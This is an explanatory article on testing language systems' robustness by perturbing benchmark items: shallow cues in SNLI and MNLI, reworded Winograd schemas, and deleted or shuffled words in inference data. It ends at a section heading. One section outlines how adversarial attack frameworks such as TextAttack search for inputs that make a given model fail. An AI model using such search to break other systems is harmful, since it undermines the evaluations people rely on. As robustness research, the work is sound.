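# Perturbing Benchmark Datasets to Test the Linguistic Robustness of Language Systems, and Why It Is Rarely Done at Scale

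## What perturbing a test set means and how the results are scored

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language, measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a recorded right answer called its label. Every system answers the same items, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Public leaderboards rank systems by such scores.

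Perturbing a test set means changing its items in a controlled way, for instance by putting every sentence into another tense or swapping words for synonyms, and then comparing a system's answers before and after. The comparison helps to show whether the system scored well because it has the ability the benchmark's makers wanted to test or because it picked up surface features that happen to correlate with the right answers in that dataset.

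### Shallow cues

A surface feature of this sort is called a shallow cue. A well-known example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 550,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, with a label for how they relate. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), one about puppies chasing a stick might be true (neutral), and one about pets sitting on a couch is false (contradiction).

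Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses. They saw a photo caption and invented one sentence for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the workers' habits. The quickest way to contradict a caption about some activity is to write that the person is sleeping, and for a caption about a dog, it is to write about a cat. In the training data, "sleeping" appears in 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses, "cat" in 1.3% and "tv" in 0.4%. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out that these three words almost never appear in entailment items, in either the training or the test portion. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that 88% of the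 hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, as are 84% of those containing "cat".

A single word doesn't help a system much, but many cues together do. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. They then split the test set into the items this classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), and ran three strong systems of the time on both parts. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy part, 72.7% on the hard part and 86.5% overall. So it was doing more than spotting cues, but its overall score overstated its ability.

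More test items from the same source would not have revealed any of this. Dataset makers usually split one pool of items at random into training and test portions, so the writers' habits appear in both. A system that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" will be right about as often in the test as in training. Another ten thousand items by the same workers would narrow the margin of error around its accuracy without changing what the accuracy measures. An item such as "A puppy naps on a rug" followed by "An animal is sleeping" would expose the rule, but the pool contains hardly any items like it.

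Gardner and colleagues call this a systematic gap. They picture the items as points on a plane, with a winding true border between two labels. If the sample leaves out the regions where the border winds, a nearly straight line separates the remaining points, and a random test sample leaves out the same regions. Filling every gap is impractical because language varies in too many ways at once, so they propose taking existing items and examining their near neighbours.

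Benchmarks newer than SNLI, which dates from 2015, also contain cues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. On held-out items, its accuracy was 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of school and professional knowledge where blind guessing gives 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether systems repeat popular falsehoods.

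Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method in *Judging by the Cover*, picking out the right TruthfulQA answer 68.9% of the time from six features of the answer text, including its length and number of negative words. They reasonably caution that true answers will often naturally be negative, because the questions concern misconceptions.

Classifiers like these show that the items contain a cue a system could exploit, but a particular system may not use it. Chandak and colleagues note that a language model that sees the question as well as the options need not rely on the shortcut. To find out whether a system does, one has to change the items and observe how it responds.

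### What should happen to the answer

How a system should respond to a perturbation depends on how the perturbation affects the label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses x for the original item, y for its label and f(x) for the system's answer, with x′ and y′ for the perturbed item and its label.

A label-preserving perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged, so y′ = y and a good system still answers y. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, in which motives "more imperative to survival than others" become motivations "more crucial to existence than others". The label can also stay the same when the meaning changes. For example, moving a story from the past to the present changes what it asserts, but not the answer to a question about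 who did what.

Edits meant to preserve the label do not always do so. In the Maslow item, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". That is still the best of the four options, but the original phrase is the name of the theory, and a student who learned the name might well hesitate. If a system fails here, it is hard to tell whether the system is brittle or the question has become harder. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving edits had changed the right answer or left human raters in disagreement. Each perturbed item therefore needs a validity check to confirm that it is still fluent, solvable and correctly labelled.

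A label-changing perturbation is a small edit that changes the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues start with a photograph and a true statement about it, that two similar chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. The new label y′ then differs from the original label y, and a good system has to change its answer to y′. They call a cluster of such expert-written edits around one item a contrast set.

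Wang and colleagues describe these two approaches as complementary. For example, a system that ignored its input and always answered "true" would never change its answer under a label-preserving edit, but a label-changing edit would expose it immediately. A system that switched its answer whenever a word changed might do well on label-changing edits to two-option items, and only label-preserving edits would reveal the problem.

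An information-removing perturbation deletes what a reader would need in order to answer, so accuracy ought to drop, and a high score is a bad sign. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole word classes from inference items. With nouns deleted, for example, "The third plant was a different type" loses "plant" and "type". If accuracy stays high, the remaining words must contain clues that have little to do with inference, so Talman and colleagues use the result to judge the dataset as much as the system.

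*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) took deletion further, removing unimportant words from an input one at a time for as long as the system kept its prediction. Often only one or two words were left, with no loss of confidence, while people shown the same shortened inputs did worse than on the originals. If deletion leaves nothing useful, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. Deletion usually leaves something useful, though, so it is less clear how far accuracy should fall, and the fairest comparison is with how people score on the same damaged items.

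A perturbation can also destroy a sentence's meaning while keeping its pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a language model "Where is Paris located?" and then "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of word classes. The model answered "France" both times. This proves little on its own, because the word "Paris" remains and may be enough to prompt "France". Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained open OLMo-2 models on artificial sentences that tied each subject area to one sentence pattern. The largest model then gave the expected answer for 93% of items whether words were replaced with synonyms or antonyms, although antonyms destroy the meaning. With random words in the pattern, the figure was only 13%, so the model's answer to the nonsense Paris question is less typical than the antonym result.

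### The linguistic axes

Wording can vary along many dimensions, or linguistic axes. The table gives one example of each. The tense example adapts a sentence from *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020), which altered 285 pronoun puzzles largely by hand. The other examples come from *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework of tests that range from spelling to dialect.

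| Axis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | beautiful | beautifull |
| Capital letters | Michael Phelps | MICHAEL Phelps |
| Punctuation and spacing | so little movie | so littlemovie |
| Word formation | new | brand-new |
| Word choice | organization | association |
| Tense | Sid explained his theory | Sid is explaining his theory |
| Voice | Billy beat Tommy | Tommy was beaten by Billy |
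| Grammatical role | Bob sued Bill | Bill sued Bob |
| Conjunction | excessive hunting | excessive hunting and poaching |
| Negation | They were afraid of the robots | They were not afraid of the robots |
| Discourse marker | Tony helped Jeff as he needed help | Tony helped Jeff, he needed help |
| Appraisal | She turns her down | She coldly turns her down |
| Style | no pleasure in watching a child suffer | no fun seeing a kid suffer |
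| Dialect (Singaporean creole English) | He would not say no | He dun wan say no |

Whether a perturbation changes an item's label depends on the task and the wording as well as the axis. Adding "not" to a film review can change its sentiment from positive to negative, but it doesn't affect a task that asks which words in the review are names. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the meaning. Otmakhova and colleagues list "doubt" as a synonym of "suspect", which works for suspecting someone's motives, but "I doubt he lied" means nearly the opposite of "I suspect he lied". For their classification tasks, they therefore had people relabel each perturbed item without seeing the original label.

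### Planned edits and adversarial search

Perturbing a test set along chosen axes is easy to confuse with an adversarial attack, which is a search for inputs that make one given system fail. The software framework *TextAttack* (2020) builds an attack from four parts: a goal, such as any wrong classification; a set of permitted changes; constraints that keep the altered text close to the original; and a search method that queries the system repeatedly, keeping the changes that look most promising, until the system fails.

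In planned perturbation, the researcher chooses the edits without looking at any system's answers and gives every system the same items. The failure rate then measures how a system handles a feature such as the passive voice in general. An attack searches for sentences that make one system fail, so its success rate measures how easily a search can find them, and other systems may handle those sentences correctly. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise against looking at a system's output while writing edits, because this biases the edits towards that system's quirks.

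Planned edits, like attacks, can show that a system fails near a given item, but a system that handles every edit correctly could still fail on neighbouring items that nobody wrote.

### Four scores

Suppose that ten items each have one label-preserving variant. A system answers items 1 to 8 correctly before the change, and items 1 to 6, 9 and 10 correctly after it. Every item falls into one of four groups, whose sizes are a, b, c and d:

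| Before | After | Size | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | a | 6 (items 1 to 6) |
| right | wrong | b | 2 (items 7 and 8) |
| wrong | right | c | 2 (items 9 and 10) |
| wrong | wrong | d | 0 |

With N for the total number of items, the accuracy difference is accuracy after the change minus accuracy before it:

Accuracy difference = (a + c)/N − (a + b)/N = (c − b)/N

In the example, accuracy is 80% both times, so the difference is zero. The comparison must use only the original items that have a perturbed version. For example, Abdou and colleagues could not switch the voice in 65 of their 285 puzzles, so the baseline is accuracy on the other 220. Under the formula above, a drop in accuracy is negative, which is how Abdou and colleagues report it, but Kostić and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and report a drop as a positive number.

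The unrobustness score U, which Otmakhova and colleagues use, counts every change between right and wrong. Let oᵢ be 1 if the system gets original item i right and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the modified item:

U = (100/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ| = 100 × (b + c)/N

Here U is 40%. U can be large even when accuracy is unchanged, because gains and losses both count toward U but cancel in the accuracy difference. A significance test on accuracy has the same limitation. Kostić and colleagues use McNemar's test, which in effect checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would allow. They are equal in this example, so the test would find no significant difference.

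Otmakhova and colleagues count an improvement against a system, reasoning that a system which gets an item right only after rewording was depending on the wording. The argument is sound when the rewording is neutral, but weaker when it makes the question clearer. Guessing also inflates U. A system that guesses at random on a two-option item will switch between right and wrong half the time, even if the text is unchanged. An LLM (large language model, a general text-generating system) can also vary from run to run, which is why Kostić and colleagues fixed the random seed and turned off random sampling. Running the unchanged items twice would show how much of U comes from this randomness.

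Stability, the measure that Abdou and colleagues use, compares the answers with each other and leaves the label out of it:

Stability = (number of items with the same answer before and after)/N

In the example, the system kept its answer on items 1 to 6 and changed it on the other four, so stability is 60%. For label-preserving edits with two options, stability equals 100% minus U. With more options it can be lower, because a system may move from one wrong answer to another, which U does not include. High stability does not prove quality, since the earlier system that always answers "true" is also perfectly stable. For label-changing edits the measure makes no sense, because a good system should change its answer.

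Consistency asks for more. It puts an original and its variants into one group and gives credit only if every answer in the group is right:

Consistency = (number of groups with every answer right)/(number of groups)

With one variant per item this is a/N, or 60% in the example. Gardner and colleagues use a measure of this type for contrast sets, and it is most useful when the edits change the label. If each item in a two-option test has one variant with the opposite label, a system that gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Consistency also depends on group size. A system with an independent 90% chance of answering each item correctly would get every item right in 81% of groups of two but only 59% of groups of five, so consistency figures from test sets with different group sizes are not directly comparable.

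### Why such studies were rare

These scores require only simple counting. It is harder to obtain the perturbed items and to find researchers with a reason to make them. In 2020 Abdou and colleagues wrote that a controlled study along several linguistic axes is "rarely possible in NLP", and gave two reasons. The first was the large size of the datasets. A few people can rewrite 285 puzzles by hand, but not half a million sentence pairs. The second was the field's focus on obtaining better results on those same datasets, which leaves little reward for showing that a good result is fragile. These two reasons may not hold equally well today.

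## The Winograd schemas in seven linguistic variations

The puzzles that Abdou and colleagues rewrote test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Their first example pairs "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" with the same sentence ending in "weak". Readers take "he" to mean the son in the first version and the man in the second. Grammar allows either reading in both versions, so readers rely on knowing that heavy people are hard to lift and weak people are bad at lifting.

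### The test and its 285 sentences

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas in 2012, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the Turing Test rewards evasion and that judges can disagree about the result. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Both sentences mention two parties and contain a pronoun that could refer to either, and the differing words determine which party it refers to. The tester draws one sentence from each pair at random.

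This pairing defeats many shallow cues. A rule such as "choose the party mentioned last" gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it gets exactly one right, which is no better than guessing. Only a cue tied to the deciding word could help, and Levesque and colleagues tried to exclude those too. They rejected a schema about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. They also advised against one in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" are too closely associated, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. The answer also has to be obvious to people. If Frank is jealous when Bill says that "he" won, the winner is Bill, but if Frank is pleased, it could be either of them.

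Sentences that meet all these conditions are hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three schemas an hour. The standard version has 285 sentences, though many studies use only the first 273. Critics complained that this was too few. Kocijan and colleagues reply that 100 items are more than enough to distinguish people, who score around 95%, from the systems of 2011, which scored little better than 50%.

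The dataset's small size and format both suited a study of wording. Each item has two options and an answer that people find obvious, so a wrong answer after rewording would be fairly easy to interpret.

### Swapping the two parties

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues had already perturbed the schemas in a simpler way in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), exchanging the two parties wherever the sentence still made sense. In one item, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open". Emma is the person who saw, and after the swap it is Janie. This is a label-changing perturbation, so a system that uses the whole sentence should change its answer, while one that relies on the name will repeat it. Some swaps produced nonsense, such as a man who breaks both his crutches and walks with ankles. Three English speakers had to agree that a swap worked,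 which left 131 items.

The systems were mostly language models, which estimate how probable a piece of text is. They replaced the pronoun with each party in turn and compared the probabilities of the two sentences. Trichelair and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. The larger version's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap. The accuracy of a combination of 14 older models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, which is close to guessing.

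The swap left the smaller GPT-2's accuracy unchanged at 54.2% under one scoring method, but the model changed its answer on only 26.7% of the items, when it should have changed every one. Trichelair and colleagues call this share "consistency", although it differs from the consistency score defined earlier, because a system that is wrong both times also changes its answer. Their figures imply that the smaller GPT-2 got both versions right for only 17.6% of the items, and the larger for 46.6%.

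They also found that 37 of the 273 items (13.5%) had stronger word associations than the rules allowed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not fallen trees, so a system can answer without following the story. The larger GPT-2 got 91.9% of these associative items right and 65.7% of the rest.

### Seven ways of rewording

Abdou and colleagues reworded the Winograd schemas without changing the correct answers. The table shows how each perturbation alters the opening of one item, in which Sid explains a theory to Mark "but he couldn't convince him".

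| Perturbation | Items | Opening of the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | Sid explained his theory to Mark |
| Tense | 281 | Sid is explaining his theory to Mark |
| Number | 253 | Sid and Johnny explained their theory to Mark and Andrew |
| Gender | 155 | Lucy explained her theory to Emma |
| Voice | 220 | The theory was explained by Sid to Mark |
| Relative clause | 283 | Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris, explained … |
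| Adverb | 283 | Sid diligently explained his theory to Mark |
| Synonym or name | 285 | John explained his theory to Jad |

The tense switch changed 247 past-tense schemas to the present continuous and the other 34 from the present to the past. The number switch made singular parties plural in 223 schemas and plural parties singular in 30. To make a named person plural, the researchers added a companion.

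The gender switch covers only 155 items because it needs parties that have a gender. In 92% of cases it replaced a first name with a randomly drawn name of the opposite gender, so a failure on these items may have as much to do with the new names as with gender.

All but two of the originals were in the active voice, so the voice switch mostly produced passives. To add relative clauses, the researchers chose from 19 templates, such as "who we had discussed", completed each one to suit the story and placed it after the first party. This puts more text between that party and the pronoun, and psycholinguists have found that such clauses make sentences harder for people to process. The adverb perturbation adds an adverb to each main verb. The last perturbation replaces each party with a synonym or, if it is a name, with another name of the same gender.

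The researchers did all this by hand, apart from sampling the names and synonyms. They give a total of 2,330 examples, which does not match their counts for the separate perturbations.

### Whether the answers survived

Abdou and colleagues tested the new items on crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers answered each item, for $0.12 each, and the majority answer counted. People got 97.9% of the originals right and between 91.2% and 96.8% of the items in each reworded set.

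Three linguistics graduate students then tried to solve 99 reworded items that most workers had missed. They marked 10 as too ambiguous, and their majority answer matched the key on 67 of the other 89. In total, they found 32 items ambiguous or answered them differently from the key. They did worst on the relative clauses, where they marked one of the 25 items as ambiguous and got 13 of the other 24 right. Some of these sentences are clumsy (the one about Sid has "which" where English needs "who"), so the items themselves probably cause part of the loss in human accuracy.

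Switching a schema to the passive voice is particularly risky because it can change the natural answer even though the sentence reports the same event. In Winograd's original example, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and "they" is the council. Kocijan and colleagues cite a passive version that begins "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", in which readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators. Such changes do not seem to have happened often in the dataset, since the experts confirmed the recorded answer for 12 of the 17 passives that the workers had missed.

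The remaining worry was that new words might give the answer away. Abdou and colleagues measured word association with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the probability of finding the words w and c together, and P(w) and P(c) are their separate probabilities. For each item, the researchers subtracted the wrong party's association with the deciding words from the right party's. A large positive difference would mean that association alone would be enough to identify the answer. The difference shrank after rewording. A baseline that always picks the more strongly associated party got 54.4% of the originals right and 51.9% to 57.4% of each reworded set, so the new items were hardly solvable by association either.

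### Accuracy and stability disagree

Abdou and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019 that were among the best of their time. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and counted the party to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. They also tested two fine-tuned systems, which had been trained further on examples of a particular task. One was BERT trained on pronoun problems, and the other was RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar puzzles.

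| | Accuracy on originals (%) | Average accuracy after rewording (%) | Average accuracy difference (points) | Average stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8 | 60.4 | −1.3 | 81.4 |
| XLNet | 64.6 | 61.6 | −2.8 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 69.8 | 64.3 | −5.2 | 79.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 70.0 | −2.8 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4 | 87.6 | −1.1 | 95.2 |
| People | 97.9 | 94.4 | −3.8 | 94.3 |

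The accuracy difference compares each reworded set with its matching originals, so it is not always the gap between the first two columns.

By that difference, people are more fragile than BERT, since they lose 3.8 points and BERT loses 1.3. But BERT is less stable, changing its answer on nearly one item in five, while people changed theirs on about one in eighteen. Because each item has two options, the two measures together show how many answers moved in each direction. On average, BERT went from right to wrong on 9.9% of items and from wrong to right on 8.7%, so its gains offset most of its losses. People went from right to wrong on 4.8% and from wrong to right on 0.9%.

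BERT's accuracy also had less room to fall, because it started only 12 points above the roughly 50% that a system scores by guessing, before and after any rewording. Abdou and colleagues note two ways to read the accuracy figures. Compared with perfect accuracy, the rewording affected people more, because their error rate rose from about 2% to nearly 6%. RoBERTa, however, lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Stability is easier to interpret because gains and losses cannot cancel out.

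The sharpest drop in accuracy was RoBERTa's on the gender switch, from 69.8% to 53.6%. The comparison is not exact, because the first figure covers all 285 originals and the second covers only the 155 items with a gender-switched version. RoBERTa's stability, which is measured on the same items before and after the switch, was also very low, as it changed its answer on 38.7% of them. BERT changed its answer on only 11.6%, so not all such systems shared the weakness.

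The three systems without fine-tuning were generally least stable when single words changed, and each changed about 30% of its answers on the synonym and name substitutions. People had more trouble with changes to the whole sentence, and were least stable, at about 91%, on relative clauses and passives. However, they took longer when number or gender changed, averaging 19 to 20 seconds per item compared with 15 for the originals.

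### The same answer whichever word decides

To find the cause of BERT's errors, Abdou and colleagues then hid the deciding word. This makes the two sentences of a pair identical, so an unbiased system should pick each party about half the time. BERT picked the party mentioned second by a margin of roughly 25 to 30 points, except in the voice-switched items, where it leaned towards the first. A passive moves the original object to the front, so the pattern suggests that BERT favours whichever party was the object of the verb. Swapping the two parties did not remove the preference, so it came from position, not from the particular names or nouns.

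Such preferences often persisted even when the deciding word was visible. In one pair of sentences, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, because "she" always has good luck in the first sentence and always wears a red turban in the second. "She" is Alice in the first and Jade in the second, but BERT gave Alice a much higher probability in both, so it was confidently right once and confidently wrong once. The researchers compared the 15% of items on which BERT most strongly favoured the right person or thing with the 15% on which it most strongly favoured the wrong one. The two groups overlapped by 50 to 60%, because so many pairs contributed a sentence to each.

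A correct answer to one sentence of a pair is therefore weak evidence that the system used the deciding word. Abdou and colleagues also scored whole pairs, giving credit only if both answers were right. This is a consistency score, as defined earlier. The systems without fine-tuning scored far lower on pairs than on single sentences. The drop was much smaller for people and for the RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande.

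### What the fine-tuning changed

That RoBERTa model was the only system whose stability matched people's, so its training data matters. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers $0.40 for each pair of sentences. To keep the topics varied, each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Other workers checked the results, and about 53,000 of 77,000 sentences passed.

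The researchers then filtered out items with hidden cues. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random subset of the items. If at least three quarters of the classifiers that had not trained on an item got it right, the item was a candidate for removal. They removed up to 500 of the easiest candidates and repeated the process until few remained. One removed item described a monkey who loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting, which a system could solve by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing he loved. The filter left 12,282 items, on which people scored 94.0% and the best system 79.1%.

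However, about 31,700 of the 40,938 items used to fine-tune RoBERTa were ones the filter had rejected, which Sakaguchi and colleagues released as additional training material. Training on them could have taught the system some of the cues that the filter was meant to remove. The items that passed the filter have problems too. Kocijan and colleagues quote one in which square tablecloths cannot cover round tables because the tablecloths "were square", which gives the answer away.

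There is still good evidence that the fine-tuning did more than teach cues. Experts wrote the Winograd sentences and crowd workers wrote the training items, yet the system kept its answers on 95% of the reworded sentences and did well on whole pairs. In a separate experiment, Abdou and colleagues found that RoBERTa performed close to chance after fine-tuning on 640 items, but far better than the version without fine-tuning after 2,558. Adding more items brought diminishing returns.

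The weakest results were on passives (83.6%) and relative clauses (86.9% accuracy and 92.2% stability). Abdou and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few of them, and in an automatic grammar analysis, only about 5% of the WinoGrande items contained passives and about 6.5% contained relative clauses. This fits the idea that fine-tuning helps mainly with the kinds of sentence it covers. But people were also least accurate on relative clauses, followed closely by passives, so these items may be harder or more often faulty. Adding passives to the training data and testing again would separate the two explanations.

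Fine-tuning largely removed the instability under these seven perturbations. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether it gave the system common sense, noting that people are robust without having practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that their own result of 90.1% on the original schemas might partly reflect quirks that the datasets share. Kocijan and colleagues add that a fine-tuned system may be able to use what it has learned about sizes and containers only to resolve a pronoun.

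### Later tests and the problem of scoring

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to WinoGrande itself. They paraphrased its 1,267 validation items, which researchers commonly use for testing because the official test labels are private. WinoGrande sentences have a blank in place of the pronoun, and the paraphrases move that blank to the end. Five LLMs proposed versions, and the team chose the best for each item and corrected 433 of them by hand. They removed 82 items whose originals were faulty. In a check of 100 paraphrases, all three annotators accepted 85, but they were judging the grammar and the position of the blank, not whether the answer was still right.

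Every system Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest version of LLaMA 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest from 69% to 58%. Google's Gemma 2 models fell by 6 to 10 points. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates how well LLMs reason, and they found that memorised test items had little effect on the scores.

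The scoring changed along with the wording. For the originals, the researchers put each option into the blank and measured the probability of the words that followed, so both options were scored on the same words. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself, which puts a long or unusual option at a disadvantage regardless of the sentence. Some of the drop may come from this, and scoring can matter a great deal. The largest Gemma 2 got 66% on the original items here, while Google had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, apparently with a different method. Similarly, RoBERTa scored 69.8% on the Winograd schemas in the study by Abdou and colleagues and 76.8% in *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022), which also used no fine-tuning but had a different scoring method.

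LLaMA 2 and Gemma 2 are also well behind current LLMs. FLUKE tests more recent models and includes pronoun puzzles, but repeating the seven perturbations on a strong system would require cleaner items. A system that agreed with the experts on every disputed relative clause would lose about four points on that set. This hardly matters for BERT, but it could account for most of a strong system's errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found the same problem in other popular benchmarks. After revising examples from fifteen of them to remove wrong labels and ambiguity, they found that leading LLMs still failed some elementary maths problems.

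Average accuracy can hide instability in newer models, just as it did with BERT. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4o answered 56.6% of one set of questions correctly in the original wording and averaged 55.8% across paraphrases. But it answered only 40.2% of the questions correctly in all of their paraphrases, and 72.2% in at least one.

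## Natural language inference with words removed or shuffled

Deleting every noun from a test item removes information readers need to solve it, whereas rewording a pronoun puzzle does not. A high score after the deletion is therefore a bad sign. The system may have inferred the answer from the remaining words or learned it beforehand.

Researchers have tried this mostly on natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The SNLI pairs about dogs and puppies are examples of this task.

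### Two ways of collecting sentence pairs

SNLI's premises are all photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a larger dataset with premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. As with SNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, which produced 433,000 pairs. In one pair, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" leaves open whether the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy, so the label is neutral.

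This method gave MNLI shallow cues similar to SNLI's. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, changed the method for their dataset, ANLI, by showing workers a passage and a target label and having them try to write a hypothesis that a strong model would label wrongly. In one item, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

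Other people then checked the labels. The researchers repeated the process over three rounds, each time against a stronger model. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong, which excludes any item where a cue led it to the right answer. Even after training on ANLI's own examples, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, compared with 91.0% on MNLI. Guessing would score 33.3% on each.

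### Cues in the hypothesis and cues in the overlap

The simple classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on SNLI hypotheses alone also worked on MNLI, where it labelled 53.9% of the items correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Negative words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, probably because adding one is an easy way to contradict a sentence. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only system on ten inference datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. They argue that inference should depend on both sentences, so a system that needs only one of them is not doing inference.

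ANLI has fewer of these cues, but it still has some. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, and it scored 60.2% on MNLI and 42.8% to 49.7% on the ANLI rounds. In rounds two and three, RoBERTa trained on both premises and hypotheses scored only slightly higher.

Another cue involves both sentences. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training items that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the pairs where the rule works, but mostly scored below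 10% on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. HANS sentences have no words removed or shuffled, so the low scores are good evidence that the systems had learned the rule or something close to it.

### What survives when words go missing

In 2021 Talman and colleagues deleted one word class at a time from MNLI. BERT, fine-tuned on intact sentence pairs, scored 83.7% on intact test pairs and 69.8% on the same pairs without nouns. When the researchers removed nouns from the training pairs too, BERT scored 73.4% on the test pairs without nouns.

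These scores look suspiciously high, but a reader could still label some of the damaged pairs correctly. BERT labelled "To be sure, not all are" followed by "Every single is a" as a contradiction, which is correct. A careful reader might do the same, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". Another pair, "The had been found in a in the" and "The that was in the was powdered", is too damaged to interpret, but "neutral" is a natural answer when one can't tell how two sentences are related, and it happens to be the right label.

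None of the Talman studies measured how well people label noun-less pairs. The nearest figures come from Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, who made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI pair, with no word left in its original place. RoBERTa correctly labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had labelled correctly when intact. The researchers emphasise that 98.7% of the pairs had at least one shuffled version with a correct answer. This is much weaker evidence, since random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

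Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the human scores are more informative than the comparison with the model. Shuffling clearly makes the task harder for people, but one expert still did far better than chance.

A system might also restore the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the deletions to eight tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language benchmarks. They also hid single nouns in one of the datasets and had RoBERTa predict them. It predicted 34.1% correctly when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% when all the other nouns were gone, which is too few to rebuild most sentences.

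Deletion is also a poor test for some tasks. RoBERTa still correctly classified 87.3% of film-review sentences as positive or negative with their nouns removed, down from 94.6%. One of the shortened sentences, "an unclassifiably awful in - and", is still clearly negative, so classifying it correctly doesn't indicate a faulty benchmark.

### How much eight language models retain

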